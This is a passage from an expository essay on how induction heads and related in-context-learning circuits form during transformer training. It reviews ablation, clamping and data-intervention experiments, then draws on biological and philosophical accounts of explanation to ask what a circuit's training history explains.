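The researchers took the ordinary model at step 5,000, when layer 4 had previous-token heads but no strong prefix-matching heads had formed in that layer or any earlier one. They then inserted layer 4's output into the same model at initialization. The later layers still had their initial random weights, but now received information about preceding tokens.

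The highest prefix-matching score in those layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest after the transfer were also among the top five in the fully trained model. There are 88 heads after layer 4, so the probability that three chosen at random would all be in the top five is at most about 1 in 11,000.

A head's random query and key weights may happen to favour matching tokens slightly. Once previous-token information becomes available, that head does slightly more prefix matching than others, and training can strengthen this tendency. The HAPAX model's remaining prefix matching may therefore partly come from its initial weights. Two of its three strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training were also among those whose scores rose in the transfer experiment.

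The effect is small, since a score of 0.122 is far below the 0.8 that strong heads reach. The layer's output also contains more than previous-token information, so the transfer does not show which information caused the effect. Both models had the same initial weights, and repeating the test from other random initial weights would show how general the result is.

### Why ablating induction heads still harms finished models

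Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, they ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads in the same layers.

In some of their tasks, the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it followed a pattern and "Bar" if it did not. In others, "Foo" and "Bar" stood for pairs of word categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing gives 50%:

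| Pattern | No ablation | Top 1% of induction heads | Random 1% | Top 3% of induction heads | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| One letter, then another repeated (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Mirrored letters (V G M G V) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

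The results for InternLM2-20B were similar, though most of the drops were smaller. The researchers also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In the repetition task, doing this to 3% of Llama's heads reduced accuracy to 58.7%, so losing the induction pattern itself caused much of the harm.

Ablation also affected ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to distinguish subjective from objective sentences, ablating the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores removed 63.8% of the benefit of examples, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%.

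These results are compatible with HAPAX partly because the tasks differ. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" are in the prompt, so a model can copy the right one once it has found a similar example. HAPAX also had poor standard sentence-level scores when it had to choose among labels in the prompt. The two studies therefore agree that copying helps with such tasks. Crosbie and Shutova did not test tasks such as supplying the capital of a new country.

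Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude the strongest function-vector heads from their ablations, so some of the harm may have come from removing some of them. Blocking the induction pattern does not fully solve this problem, because function-vector heads may need to attend to the same labels.

Both results could hold even on the same task. A model can come to rely on induction heads if it trains with them, but may learn to do the task another way if strong ones don't form. Ablation removes the heads after the rest of the model has adapted to them, with no chance to adapt again. How much a finished model relies on them also depends on its architecture. Kapl and colleagues found that ablating larger shares of induction heads harmed few-shot performance more in a model that applied some of its layers twice than in an ordinary one.

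Some abilities survive the ablation of copying heads, even in finished models. When Feucht and colleagues ablated a few heads that copy single tokens and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it tended to paraphrase. When asked to copy code, it wrote a different version with the same meaning.

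## More complex in-context abilities and how far their histories have been followed

The HAPAX experiments showed that a language model can learn abstractive tasks without a phase change, but they did not show which circuits form as it learns them. Most of the detailed evidence about this comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. The circuits in these models have more complicated histories than the induction head does. A circuit may form in several stages, or lose its function while some of its parts survive. In one task, the variety of the training data determines which of two circuits forms.

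### Inferring the task from examples

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) designed a problem that copying can't solve. The model sees four items, each followed by its label, and then has to label a fifth. There are 64 classes of items, 32 labels and three tasks, each of which assigns labels to the classes differently. All the examples in a sequence come from the same task.

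Suppose class X has label 5 in the first task, 12 in the second and 20 in the third. If X is not among the examples, the model has to infer the task from the examples it does have and then recall X's label in that task.

The model had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Its accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed at each one:

| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
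|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query attends to itself | The query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | The query attends to the examples' labels | The query attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to its own item | The query attends to the examples' labels | 100% |

In phase 1, the model ignores the examples and in effect guesses among the labels that X has in the three tasks. In phase 2, it uses information about which labels occur, but not which items they belong to. In phase 3, the first layer combines each label with its item, so the second layer can use complete item-label pairs.

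Minegishi and colleagues worked out why labels alone help, using a simpler version with two tasks. Every class has its own label, no class appears twice in a sequence, and no class has the same label in both tasks. If X can only be 5 or 12, and 12 occurs among the examples, then 12 belongs to another item and the answer must be 5. With K classes, the wrong candidate belongs to one of the K − 1 other classes. Four of those are in the examples, so the model can rule it out with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise it has to guess:

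accuracy = 4/(K − 1) + ½ × (1 − 4/(K − 1))

This gives 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the phase 2 attention pattern came very close to these values. This match is better evidence about the circuit than the timing of the steps, because the restriction tests what the circuit can do by itself.

The phase 2 circuit might also explain why language models often do nearly as well when the examples in a prompt have random labels. As phase 2 began, the researchers' model became more accurate on sequences in which the labels had been shuffled among the examples. It is still a conjecture that language models contain a similar circuit.

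When trained on only one task, with the query's item always among the examples, the same architecture formed an ordinary induction circuit in a single step. In both this circuit and the phase 3 circuit, the first layer attaches each item to the label after it. In the second layer, an induction head picks out the label whose item matches the query, whereas the phase 3 head gathers information from all the examples. The phase 3 circuit also has no single moment of formation, because its first-layer head changes roles twice as the circuit develops.

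The early phases may not be necessary. With 128 or 256 classes, accuracy went straight from the first plateau to 100%, and when items of the same class varied a lot, both plateaus disappeared. But a circuit may still form without a visible plateau. With 256 classes in the two-task version, the phase 2 circuit would add less than one percentage point to accuracy, which would be hard to see. In a model with two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, yet one head still showed the phase 2 pattern after about 30,000 steps.

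The ability is also narrower than the researchers' term for it, "meta-learning", might suggest. The model chooses among three tasks that it has already memorised, so the results do not show how a model comes to learn an unfamiliar task from its prompt. The researchers found similar attention patterns in GPT2-XL, an already trained language model, on a sentiment task, with labels attending to their texts mostly in early layers and the query attending to the labels mostly in later ones. They averaged attention over all the heads in each layer and ran no ablations on GPT2-XL, so these patterns are weak evidence that it has the same circuit.

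### In-context learning that fades

The task-inference circuit was the last stage of its model's training, but in other tasks in-context learning is only temporary. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) returned to the Omniglot task of Chan and colleagues, which a model can solve either from memory or from the context. They trained most of their models for 50 million steps, whereas the earlier study had stopped after 500,000.

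To test for in-context learning, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each sequence, so memorised labels were useless. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, even though the training loss kept falling.

Deeper models were no less prone to this fading. The decline was more gradual when there were more characters to memorise, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, at least for as long as the researchers trained the models. Longer internal vectors also slowed it. In separate runs where only one strategy could work, longer vectors consistently improved memorisation but not in-context learning. The researchers concluded that the two strategies compete for space in the model, and that longer vectors ease the competition. They saw the same fading when they replaced the drawings with token vectors from the Llama language models, but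 they did not test for it in a language model.

*Toward understanding in-context vs. in-weight learning* offers another possible reason besides competition for space: a model eventually sees even rare classes often enough to memorise them, and then has less use for the context. This would explain cases where memorisation ends up more accurate, but not why in-context learning should fade when both strategies can solve the task, as they can here.

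Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the answer in a model small enough to take apart. It had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two labelled drawings and a query, and there were 12,800 classes. The researchers used four tests to tell the model's strategies apart. In the examples below, X always had label 24 during training, Y had 25 and Z had 26:

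| Test | Labelled examples | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 |
| Memory only | Y 25, Z 26 | X | 24 |
| Memory, with the right label in view | Y 24, Z 26 | X | 24 |
| Conflict | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 from context, 24 from memory |

The finished model barely beat chance on the memory-only test but scored 98.7% on the third test, where chance was 50%. It had learned a hybrid strategy. It remembered which label belonged to the query but could produce that label only by copying it from the context. In the conflict test, the model at first answered 25 and later 24. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the balance gradually shifted towards the hybrid.

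### A circuit that loses one half and keeps the other

The in-context strategy used an ordinary induction circuit. To find out what happened to it, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run. When they replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with its final version, the models behaved almost exactly as before, except at checkpoints from the first flat stretch of training. When they froze the first layer at some checkpoint and let the second continue to change, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

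The switch therefore happened in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position. The second-layer induction heads kept copying labels, but now as part of the hybrid strategy.

Further experiments tested whether the shared layer helps in-context learning to develop. On data with shuffled labels, where only the in-context strategy works, the model got stuck on a long plateau. When the researchers clamped the second layer to its final weights from the ordinary run, the model learned the same data quickly. Those weights could have helped because their model had once used in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with a second layer from a model trained only on the hybrid strategy. That layer also helped, but only if it came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier versions were presumably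 too undeveloped, and later ones too specialised.

This explains how a strategy can emerge and then lose out. The reward for the hybrid strategy trains the second layer, the in-context strategy needs the same layer, and its own first-layer part develops faster. Singh and colleagues call the mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and captured it by extending the product model from their clamping study:

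L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁, the error of the in-context strategy, depends on the product of a, b and c. E₂, the error of the hybrid strategy, depends on d, b and c. Both strategies use the second-layer parts b and c, while a and d are competing uses of the first layer. The last term penalises having both a and d at once. Because μ is positive, the loss can reach zero only through the hybrid strategy. But d is a longer vector than a and takes more time to learn, so in simulations a grew first and later fell back to zero.

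If μ is zero, the faster strategy should win permanently. In the real task, the in-context strategy may be slightly worse because it has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character. The researchers therefore put the identical drawing in the context. In-context learning then persisted, and in a 12-layer model it showed no sign of declining during the run. Because the toy model led to a successful intervention, it deserves more confidence than if it had only reproduced a curve.

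These results complicate any attempt to explain the final heads by their origin. Someone who examined only the finished model would find second-layer heads that copy labels, with no sign that they had once completed an induction circuit as part of a strategy the model no longer uses. Explaining why in-context learning appeared also requires mentioning the hybrid strategy, which came to dominate only later. The data reward the hybrid strategy from the first step, so its parts start to develop long before it takes over.

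In studies that follow heads by their scores, an induction head can stop passing an induction test because an earlier layer now sends it different information, even if its own weights have hardly changed. This might explain some of the fading heads that Xu found in OLMoE. Swapping layers between checkpoints would be one way to test this.

### How the variety of the data decides between two circuits

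In both Omniglot studies, the model could get the right label from either memory or context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, *Physical Review X*, November 2026) examined a similar choice, but one where both options count as in-context learning because the model has to read the sequence either way.

The task comes from Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. As in the Markov task of Edelman and colleagues, the model predicts the next state of a chain, here with ten states. But the training sequences come from a fixed set of K chains instead of a new chain each time. The model has two layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, and there are two good strategies:

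- It can count which states have followed the current one, using a statistical induction head. This also works for chains it has never seen.
- It can recognise which of the K chains produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities from memory. This needs a shorter sequence, but the model has to store all K chains and does badly on new ones.

Gibson and colleagues traced the second strategy to a circuit that they call a task recognition head. The first attention layer attends to the previous state, as in an induction circuit, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, without searching for matches:

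φₙ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second MLP then combines the average φₙ, which the researchers call a task vector, with the current state to predict the next state. When they replaced the average from one chain with that from another, the model's predictions followed the other chain. This is direct evidence that the rest of the model uses the vector to identify the chain.

Which circuit the model ends up with depends on K:

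| Chains in the training data | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The model memorises the chains and never forms an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head forms, but memorisation later takes over |
| More than about 7,000 | An induction head forms and should remain in use |

The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head forms before the model memorises the chains. The model takes longer to memorise more chains, but the head takes about the same time to form however many there are. In each of 64 runs with 94 chains, the head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 steps.

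A small lead can determine which circuit comes to dominate, because the model's prediction is roughly a mixture of what the two circuits predict. If one circuit has 90% of the weight, the training signal for the other shrinks to a tenth. The leading circuit therefore keeps improving while the other stalls, even if the other would eventually have been better.

The researchers tested this by changing how fast each competitor was learned. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention roughly doubled the threshold. This change mainly held back the induction head, because memorisation at first relies only on how often each state occurs. In a second test, they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first test is cleaner because it left the architecture and the available information unchanged.

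The upper threshold is less certain. Because no model can train forever, the researchers extrapolated it from how long memorisation took to overtake the induction head. That time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², which puts the threshold at about 7,000 and means that halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the time. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains each model had memorised, gave about 5,000.

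Limited capacity probably explains this threshold. In a simplified recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the task vector cut the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the MLP that builds the vector made little difference. Earlier papers offered speed and capacity as rival explanations of when models stop memorising. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), for example, supports the speed explanation. In this task, each explanation applies to a different threshold.

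Behaviour alone can't identify a mechanism. With enough different chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition, the stripped-down circuit could predict new chains well without any induction head. Finding attention to the previous state doesn't identify the circuit either, since both circuits start with that step.

Gibson and colleagues also found what starts the induction head forming. The loss is almost flat before the head forms, so it is not obvious why training should move towards it. In their random chains, a state is slightly more likely than usual to return after two steps. The previous state is therefore a weak clue to the next one, so training can push the first layer to attend to it before any induction head can use the result. When the researchers removed this regularity, attention to the previous state grew much more slowly at first.

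The head therefore starts to form because of a property of the data that has little to do with what the finished head does. The derivation is for a heavily simplified transformer, and the theory misses some effects of more sophisticated training methods.

### Fuzzy induction in Claude Haiku 3.5

In these studies, in-context learning means selecting a task, looking up a label or counting transitions, depending on the set-up. Park and colleagues warn that these differences make it unclear how far the findings generalise. Research on deployed language models, by contrast, can examine abilities that people use, but usually only after training has finished.

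*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for examining attention heads. The researchers used it to study fuzzy induction, or induction by approximate matching, in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

In one poem, a line ends with "dream" and a later one with "gleam". At "gleam", a head attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The researchers split the attention score into contributions from features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity. The largest contribution came from a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, matched with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching rhymes. It then copied the line break just as a literal induction head would.

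Other heads in the same model matched antonyms, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of two lists, or words across languages. Literal copying was more typical of early layers, while fuzzy matching was more typical of middle layers.

This is a fairly complete constitutive explanation of one head's behaviour on one poem. Since the copying half is the same as in literal induction, a literal head might have formed first and later started matching sounds too. But the head could equally have matched sounds from the start, and Luger and colleagues did not study training. The closest evidence is that Feucht and colleagues saw a similar shift in some concept induction heads.

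### What it would take to supply the history

According to *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), there is still no causal account of which conditions language models need for in-context learning. Such an account for fuzzy induction would require at least three things.

**Public checkpoints.** Outside researchers have no access to Claude Haiku 3.5's checkpoints, so they would have to do this work on an open model. They could use HeadVis, since Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. It is hosted on Neuronpedia, which includes Olmo 3 7B from Allen AI. Pythia and earlier OLMo models already have public checkpoints. Analysing features at each checkpoint would take more work, because features found in the finished model may not exist earlier in training.

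The usual induction score counts only exact matches, so it misses the rhyming head. A better score could use pairs of poems that differ in a single line ending, which rhymes with an earlier line in only one version. It would have to measure both the difference in attention to the earlier line break and the effect on the prediction.

Even a carefully designed score may capture only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues describe a head that singled out the one foreign city in a list in 98% of their test sentences, but whose behaviour on ordinary text was much harder to summarise. A score for one ability also cannot substitute for a score for a similar one. *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning dynamics* reports that two closely related recall abilities emerged at different times in small transformers.

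Checkpoints could show that literal copying comes before fuzzy matching, but not that fuzzy matching depends on it. Intervening during training with the HAPAX loss mask could test this dependence. The mask removes the reward for repeating an exact pair of tokens, but should leave most of the incentive for fuzzy induction. For example, if a line break has followed "dream" but not "gleam" earlier in the text, a line break after "gleam" still counts towards the loss, provided the two words do not end in the same token.

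If rhyming heads formed at the usual time in a HAPAX model, that would show they do not need strong literal induction heads as precursors. If they formed late or not at all, they might need those precursors, or the mask, which also discourages exact copying, might have weakened the output half that both kinds of head share. Clamping that half, as in the Omniglot experiments, could help separate the two explanations, but nobody has clamped part of an induction circuit while training a large language model.

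## What a record of formation explains and what it does not

Researchers can describe how a rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 works without knowing how it formed. Whether its history matters depends on what they want to explain.

### Watching training or studying the finished model

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argued that researchers who look only at finished models tend to produce plausible stories instead of explanations. In her opening example, Europeans believed for centuries that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a generous host. Someone who knows how the cuckoo's habit evolved sees the same feeding but recognizes that the bird has been deceived.

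Saphra listed several ways a structure inside a network can mislead. It may have lost its function during training, like the human tailbone. It may have needed something else to develop first, as a complex eye needs light sensing, or it may be a side effect that was never useful.

The Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. These neurons look essential, yet networks perform better when researchers prevent them from developing. Switching off a neuron in a finished network could not have revealed this, because the rest of the network may have come to depend on it. To learn how a network would have developed without a structure, researchers have to change its training.

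Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), by contrast, hold in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the reason for a model's prediction lies in its internal mechanisms, and that an explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. One can extend this view to training history. Two models with identical weights would assign the same probabilities after every prompt, even if one had trained for months and someone had typed in the other's weights by hand. So for anyone who knows the weights, the history adds nothing to the explanation of how the model came to predict "lamp".

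That argument is sound, and it weakens the comparison with the tailbone. Xu ablated three fading heads in the finished Pythia 1B model and found that they no longer contributed to copying. The earlier checkpoints showed only that they had once been induction heads. Saphra herself accepts that some functions are obvious without a history, such as the eye's role in seeing.

A trained model's weights do not show what different training would have produced, and sometimes weights do not even show what kind of difference separates two models. Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained from different random starts fell into distinct clusters. The clusters might have been different outcomes, or one might have contained models that were learning more slowly and would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached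 to it, although some others moved to a better one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims call for different explanations. Someone who wants to stop a finished model from copying a confidential document needs to know how it copies now, but to train a model that copies less, they would need to know what makes copying develop.

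### Four questions about one head

Head 3, the strongest induction head in the model that Singh and colleagues trained on shuffled labels, raises four separate questions about origin.

The model has an induction head because the labels changed in every sequence, which made memorising them useless, and because a two-layer transformer can look them up in the context. When the labels stayed fixed, a similar model learned a different strategy.

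The clamping experiments traced the delay in the head's formation to parts that were of little use without one another. In language models, too, different factors govern whether induction heads form and when they do. Reliable repetition largely determines whether they form, while batch size and context size predict when.

Head 3, rather than one of the other seven heads in its layer, learned to copy because of the random starting weights and the heads' effects on one another. Neither helps explain why the model copies at all, since any of the eight could learn the task.

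Head 3 may persist because training maintains it or because nothing has removed it. Ablating it lowers accuracy slightly, so keeping it still helps reduce the loss somewhat. How a head formed may be of little use in predicting whether it will last, since two Pythia 1B heads that started out almost equally strong ended up with very different strengths.

A complete record of training would contain the causes behind all four answers. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, so nothing about the process is hidden. But the process is complex, and a log of billions of weights at every step would not show which changes mattered, or for which question.

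### Mayr's proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have long had a similar problem with the word "why". Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its migration on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, all of them correct:

- The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter.
- Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The screech owl nesting next to it has not, and stays.
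- The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to leave.
- A mass of cold air passed over that day.

Mayr called the shorter days and the cold air proximate causes, because they acted on this bird at that time. He called the winter food shortage and the bird's inherited constitution ultimate causes, which natural selection built into the species over thousands of generations.

Under this division, the prompt and the induction circuit are proximate causes of the prediction "lamp", and the training that produced the circuit is an ultimate cause. Studies of finished models therefore concentrate on proximate causes. This focus may come naturally. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological research suggesting that people explain an event by the mechanisms closest to it.

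Training also combines two processes that Mayr kept apart, development and evolution. A series of checkpoints follows one model as it changes, much like a biologist following a tadpole. But a tadpole develops according to inherited genes, whereas training itself writes the weights, so in that respect it is more like evolution. Biologists have had trouble with this boundary too. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, published fifty years after Mayr's paper, questions whether his distinction is still useful and mentions current debates over evolution and development.

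Mayr illustrated the confusion between proximate and ultimate causes with a dispute about tadpoles. Earlier writers had explained the growth of their legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes legs grow at any time, even in tadpoles too young to live on land. Mayr considered the explanations compatible, since the gland is a proximate cause and the advantage on land is an ultimate one. Similarly, clamping part of an induction circuit makes the rest form sooner, but this does not replace the explanation that the circuit forms because copying lowers the loss.

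That second explanation requires no checkpoints. If a model gives the right word a probability of 5% without copying and 50% with it, copying lowers the loss on that word by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Repeated text has many such words, so a finished induction head is clearly useful.

However, the benefit of the finished head does not explain how its parts began to form, because gradient descent responds only to what lowers the loss at the current weights. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain experiments, the first layer began attending to the previous state because of a regularity that had little to do with the finished head. The HAPAX model developed some prefix matching without any reward for copying.

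A training history can explain both how an induction circuit develops step by step and why the loss favours copying, but the two explanations need different evidence. Checkpoints show the order of events. The reason the loss favours copying comes from the data and the loss function, and it may be different for an early part of the circuit than for the finished circuit.

### Sober's equilibrium explanation

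The order of events in training might not matter if training would have led to the same result anyway. *Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) describes explanations in which different histories would lead to the same outcome, using the example of R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species have equal numbers of males and females.

Suppose males are rarer at birth. The average male then has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren and the share of males rises. If females are rarer, the reverse happens. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, gives a general formula for the proportion of sons:

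r = C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

Here C₁ is the amount of resources needed to raise a son and C₂ the amount needed to raise a daughter. If the two amounts are equal, half the offspring are sons, and if daughters need twice as much, two thirds are. The formula does not include the population's earlier sex ratios. Rice quotes Sober as saying that the outcome would have occurred "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired".

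Philosophers disagree about whether this is still a causal explanation. Rice argues that leaving out the actual causes often makes the explanation better, because including one population's path would tie it to that population. Michael Strevens, whom Rice criticises, compares the case to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin. An explanation that omits the ball's exact path still gives some causal information, namely that the ball started somewhere on the rim. Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, accepts that such explanations need not list the actual causes, but argues that they are still causal. Among other things, they describe the constraints that lead a system to its equilibrium.

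We can answer the question for induction heads without settling that dispute. An equilibrium explanation predicts that a brief disturbance will change how a model develops but not its final state, and the document experiments fit this prediction well. Deleting influential documents while the heads were forming delayed them, but runs with deletions and runs with duplications eventually reached similar scores.

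Sustained changes to the data had a larger effect than brief ones. Induction heads hardly formed when Wang and Murfet gave strongly repetitive tokens no weight throughout training. This result is compatible with an equilibrium explanation, because a sustained change moves the equilibrium itself, while a brief one only displaces the system from it. In Fisher's model, for example, doubling the resources needed to raise a daughter changes the predicted sex ratio.

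An early attempt by Şahin and colleagues to suppress induction heads failed. They reset strong heads to random weights, but the model formed more because copying still lowered the loss.

The fit has limits. Pendergraft distinguishes global equilibria, which a system reaches from almost any starting point, from local ones, which it reaches only from a certain range. Even in Fisher-like cases, selection that favours the rarer of two traits cannot bring back a trait that has disappeared completely. Similarly, in the product model of the induction circuit, three parts that start at exactly 0 stay there.

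Near a boundary, the same conditions can lead to different results. Mayr described experiments in which two species of flour beetle shared a container and one always displaced the other. At 34°C and 70% humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials. At 29°C and the same humidity, it won 55 of 66 and *Tribolium confusum* won the rest. Gibson and colleagues found a similar split among models trained near their lower threshold. Some formed an induction head early, and others formed none during the run. Near such a boundary, a model's own training path helps explain why it has an induction head at all.

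The effect of a brief change to training may also depend on when it happens. When Lee and colleagues gave extra weight to repeated pairs very early in training, they delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. With only one random initialization and 15,000 training steps, the experiment can't establish whether stable heads would eventually have formed.

In typical language-model training, an equilibrium explanation plausibly accounts for why a model has induction heads and why it continues to have some. It does not explain when they form or which heads do the copying, and those heads can change while the model's ability to copy remains.

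### Why changing training is better evidence than watching it

Statements about what a model would have become are easy to make and hard to check. The interventionist account of explanation, which James Woodward helped to develop, gives them a definite meaning. According to Hitchcock and Woodward, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Their example is the height Y of a plant that receives an amount X₁ of water and X₂ of fertiliser:

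Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

U stands for everything else that affects the height. The formula explains the height if changing the water by some amount would change the height by a₁ times that amount, even though the formula is far from a law of nature. Woodward (1997) calls such a relationship invariant, meaning that it stays the same when one changes various other things.

Suppose a gardener always gives more fertiliser to the plants that get more water. Measuring the plants would show that the well-watered ones are taller, but not whether the water or the fertiliser caused this. Changing the water while keeping the fertiliser the same would show the effect of the water alone.

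Many abilities and internal structures improve together during an ordinary training run. If prefix matching and another ability rise together across checkpoints, one may have caused the other, or both may depend on something else. When HAPAX changed the reward for copying, strong prefix matching largely disappeared, yet the model put verbs into the past tense more accurately than the ordinary model did.

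An intervention also has to be reasonably specific. If the gardener's water contains fertiliser, watering more does not isolate the effect of water. HAPAX and smeared keys both have this problem, because each changed something besides its target.

Aoyama and colleagues' equation for when induction heads form does well by Woodward's standard. The researchers set the batch size and context size of their models themselves, so the equation describes what happens when someone changes them. To that extent it explains the timing, even though it doesn't describe the circuit. Its invariance is limited, since it fails for very short contexts and becomes less accurate for very long ones.

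Observing training can still rule out explanations. If an ability appears before a mechanism does, the mechanism cannot have produced the ability initially. Comparing many training runs with different random starts is more informative than following one. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if structure and behaviour vary together across many runs while everything else stays the same, they are probably linked. But she wrote in The Gradient that causal claims require interventions. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance, for example, intervene by exposing bacteria to antibiotics.

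### What the prompt explains and what training explains

A prediction made by copying has a short history in the prompt and a long one in training. Take the text "Tamsin Orrel arrived early. Everyone greeted Tamsin", and suppose that each name is one token and that the training data never contained "Tamsin Orrel". An induction head makes "Orrel" more likely as the next word. Changing the surname in the prompt and changing the training have different effects, shown here in idealised form:

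| First sentence of the prompt | Model that learned to copy | Model that never learned to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsin Orrel arrived early. | Favours "Orrel" | Favours neither surname |
| Tamsin Quade arrived early. | Favours "Quade" | Favours neither surname |

The prompt explains why the model favours "Orrel" over "Quade", because changing the pair in the prompt changes the prediction while the weights stay the same. Training explains why the model repeats the pair at all. Both are necessary, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the prediction comes from each.

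Mayr made a similar distinction between two kinds of inherited behaviour. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest but seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, without ever having seen one, so it must inherit the pattern it recognises. A gosling follows the first moving object it meets, so it inherits only the capacity to acquire a pattern. A model that has memorised "Marie Curie" in its weights is like the cowbird, while an induction head is like the gosling because it takes the pattern from its context.

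With "Tamsin Orrel", it is easy to separate what the model learned in training from what it took from the prompt, because training could not have supplied the pair. The same is true of tests on random tokens. With "Marie Curie", a model might predict the surname from memory, from an earlier mention in the prompt, or from both. Deleting the earlier mention would show how much it had contributed.

When the prompt selects a task, it is harder to separate what the prompt explains from what training explains. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer "Cairo" comes from the weights. If the examples paired countries with languages instead, the answer would be "Arabic". The prompt explains why the model gives a capital and not a language, but only because the model learned both relations, and how to tell them apart, in training.

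What a model can infer from the examples in its context can depend on what it learned in training. In Minegishi and colleagues' two-task experiment, a model could use one item's label to rule out a candidate answer for another, but only if it had already learned the possible labels and that no two items in a sequence shared one.

The division is even harder to make with the Markov chains of Gibson and colleagues, because two models can make similar predictions on the same sequence in different ways. A model with a statistical induction head gets the probabilities from the sequence, while one with a task recognition head gets them from its weights.

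Editing the sequence would distinguish a model with an induction head from one with a task recognition head. Suppose the current state is c, and someone changes what follows a few earlier occurrences of a without changing anything that followed c. The counts for c stay the same, so a model with an induction head should hardly change its prediction. A model with a task recognition head averages over all the transitions, so the edit could make it recognise a different chain and change what it predicts after c. So how much of the prediction comes from the prompt depends on which circuit training has produced.
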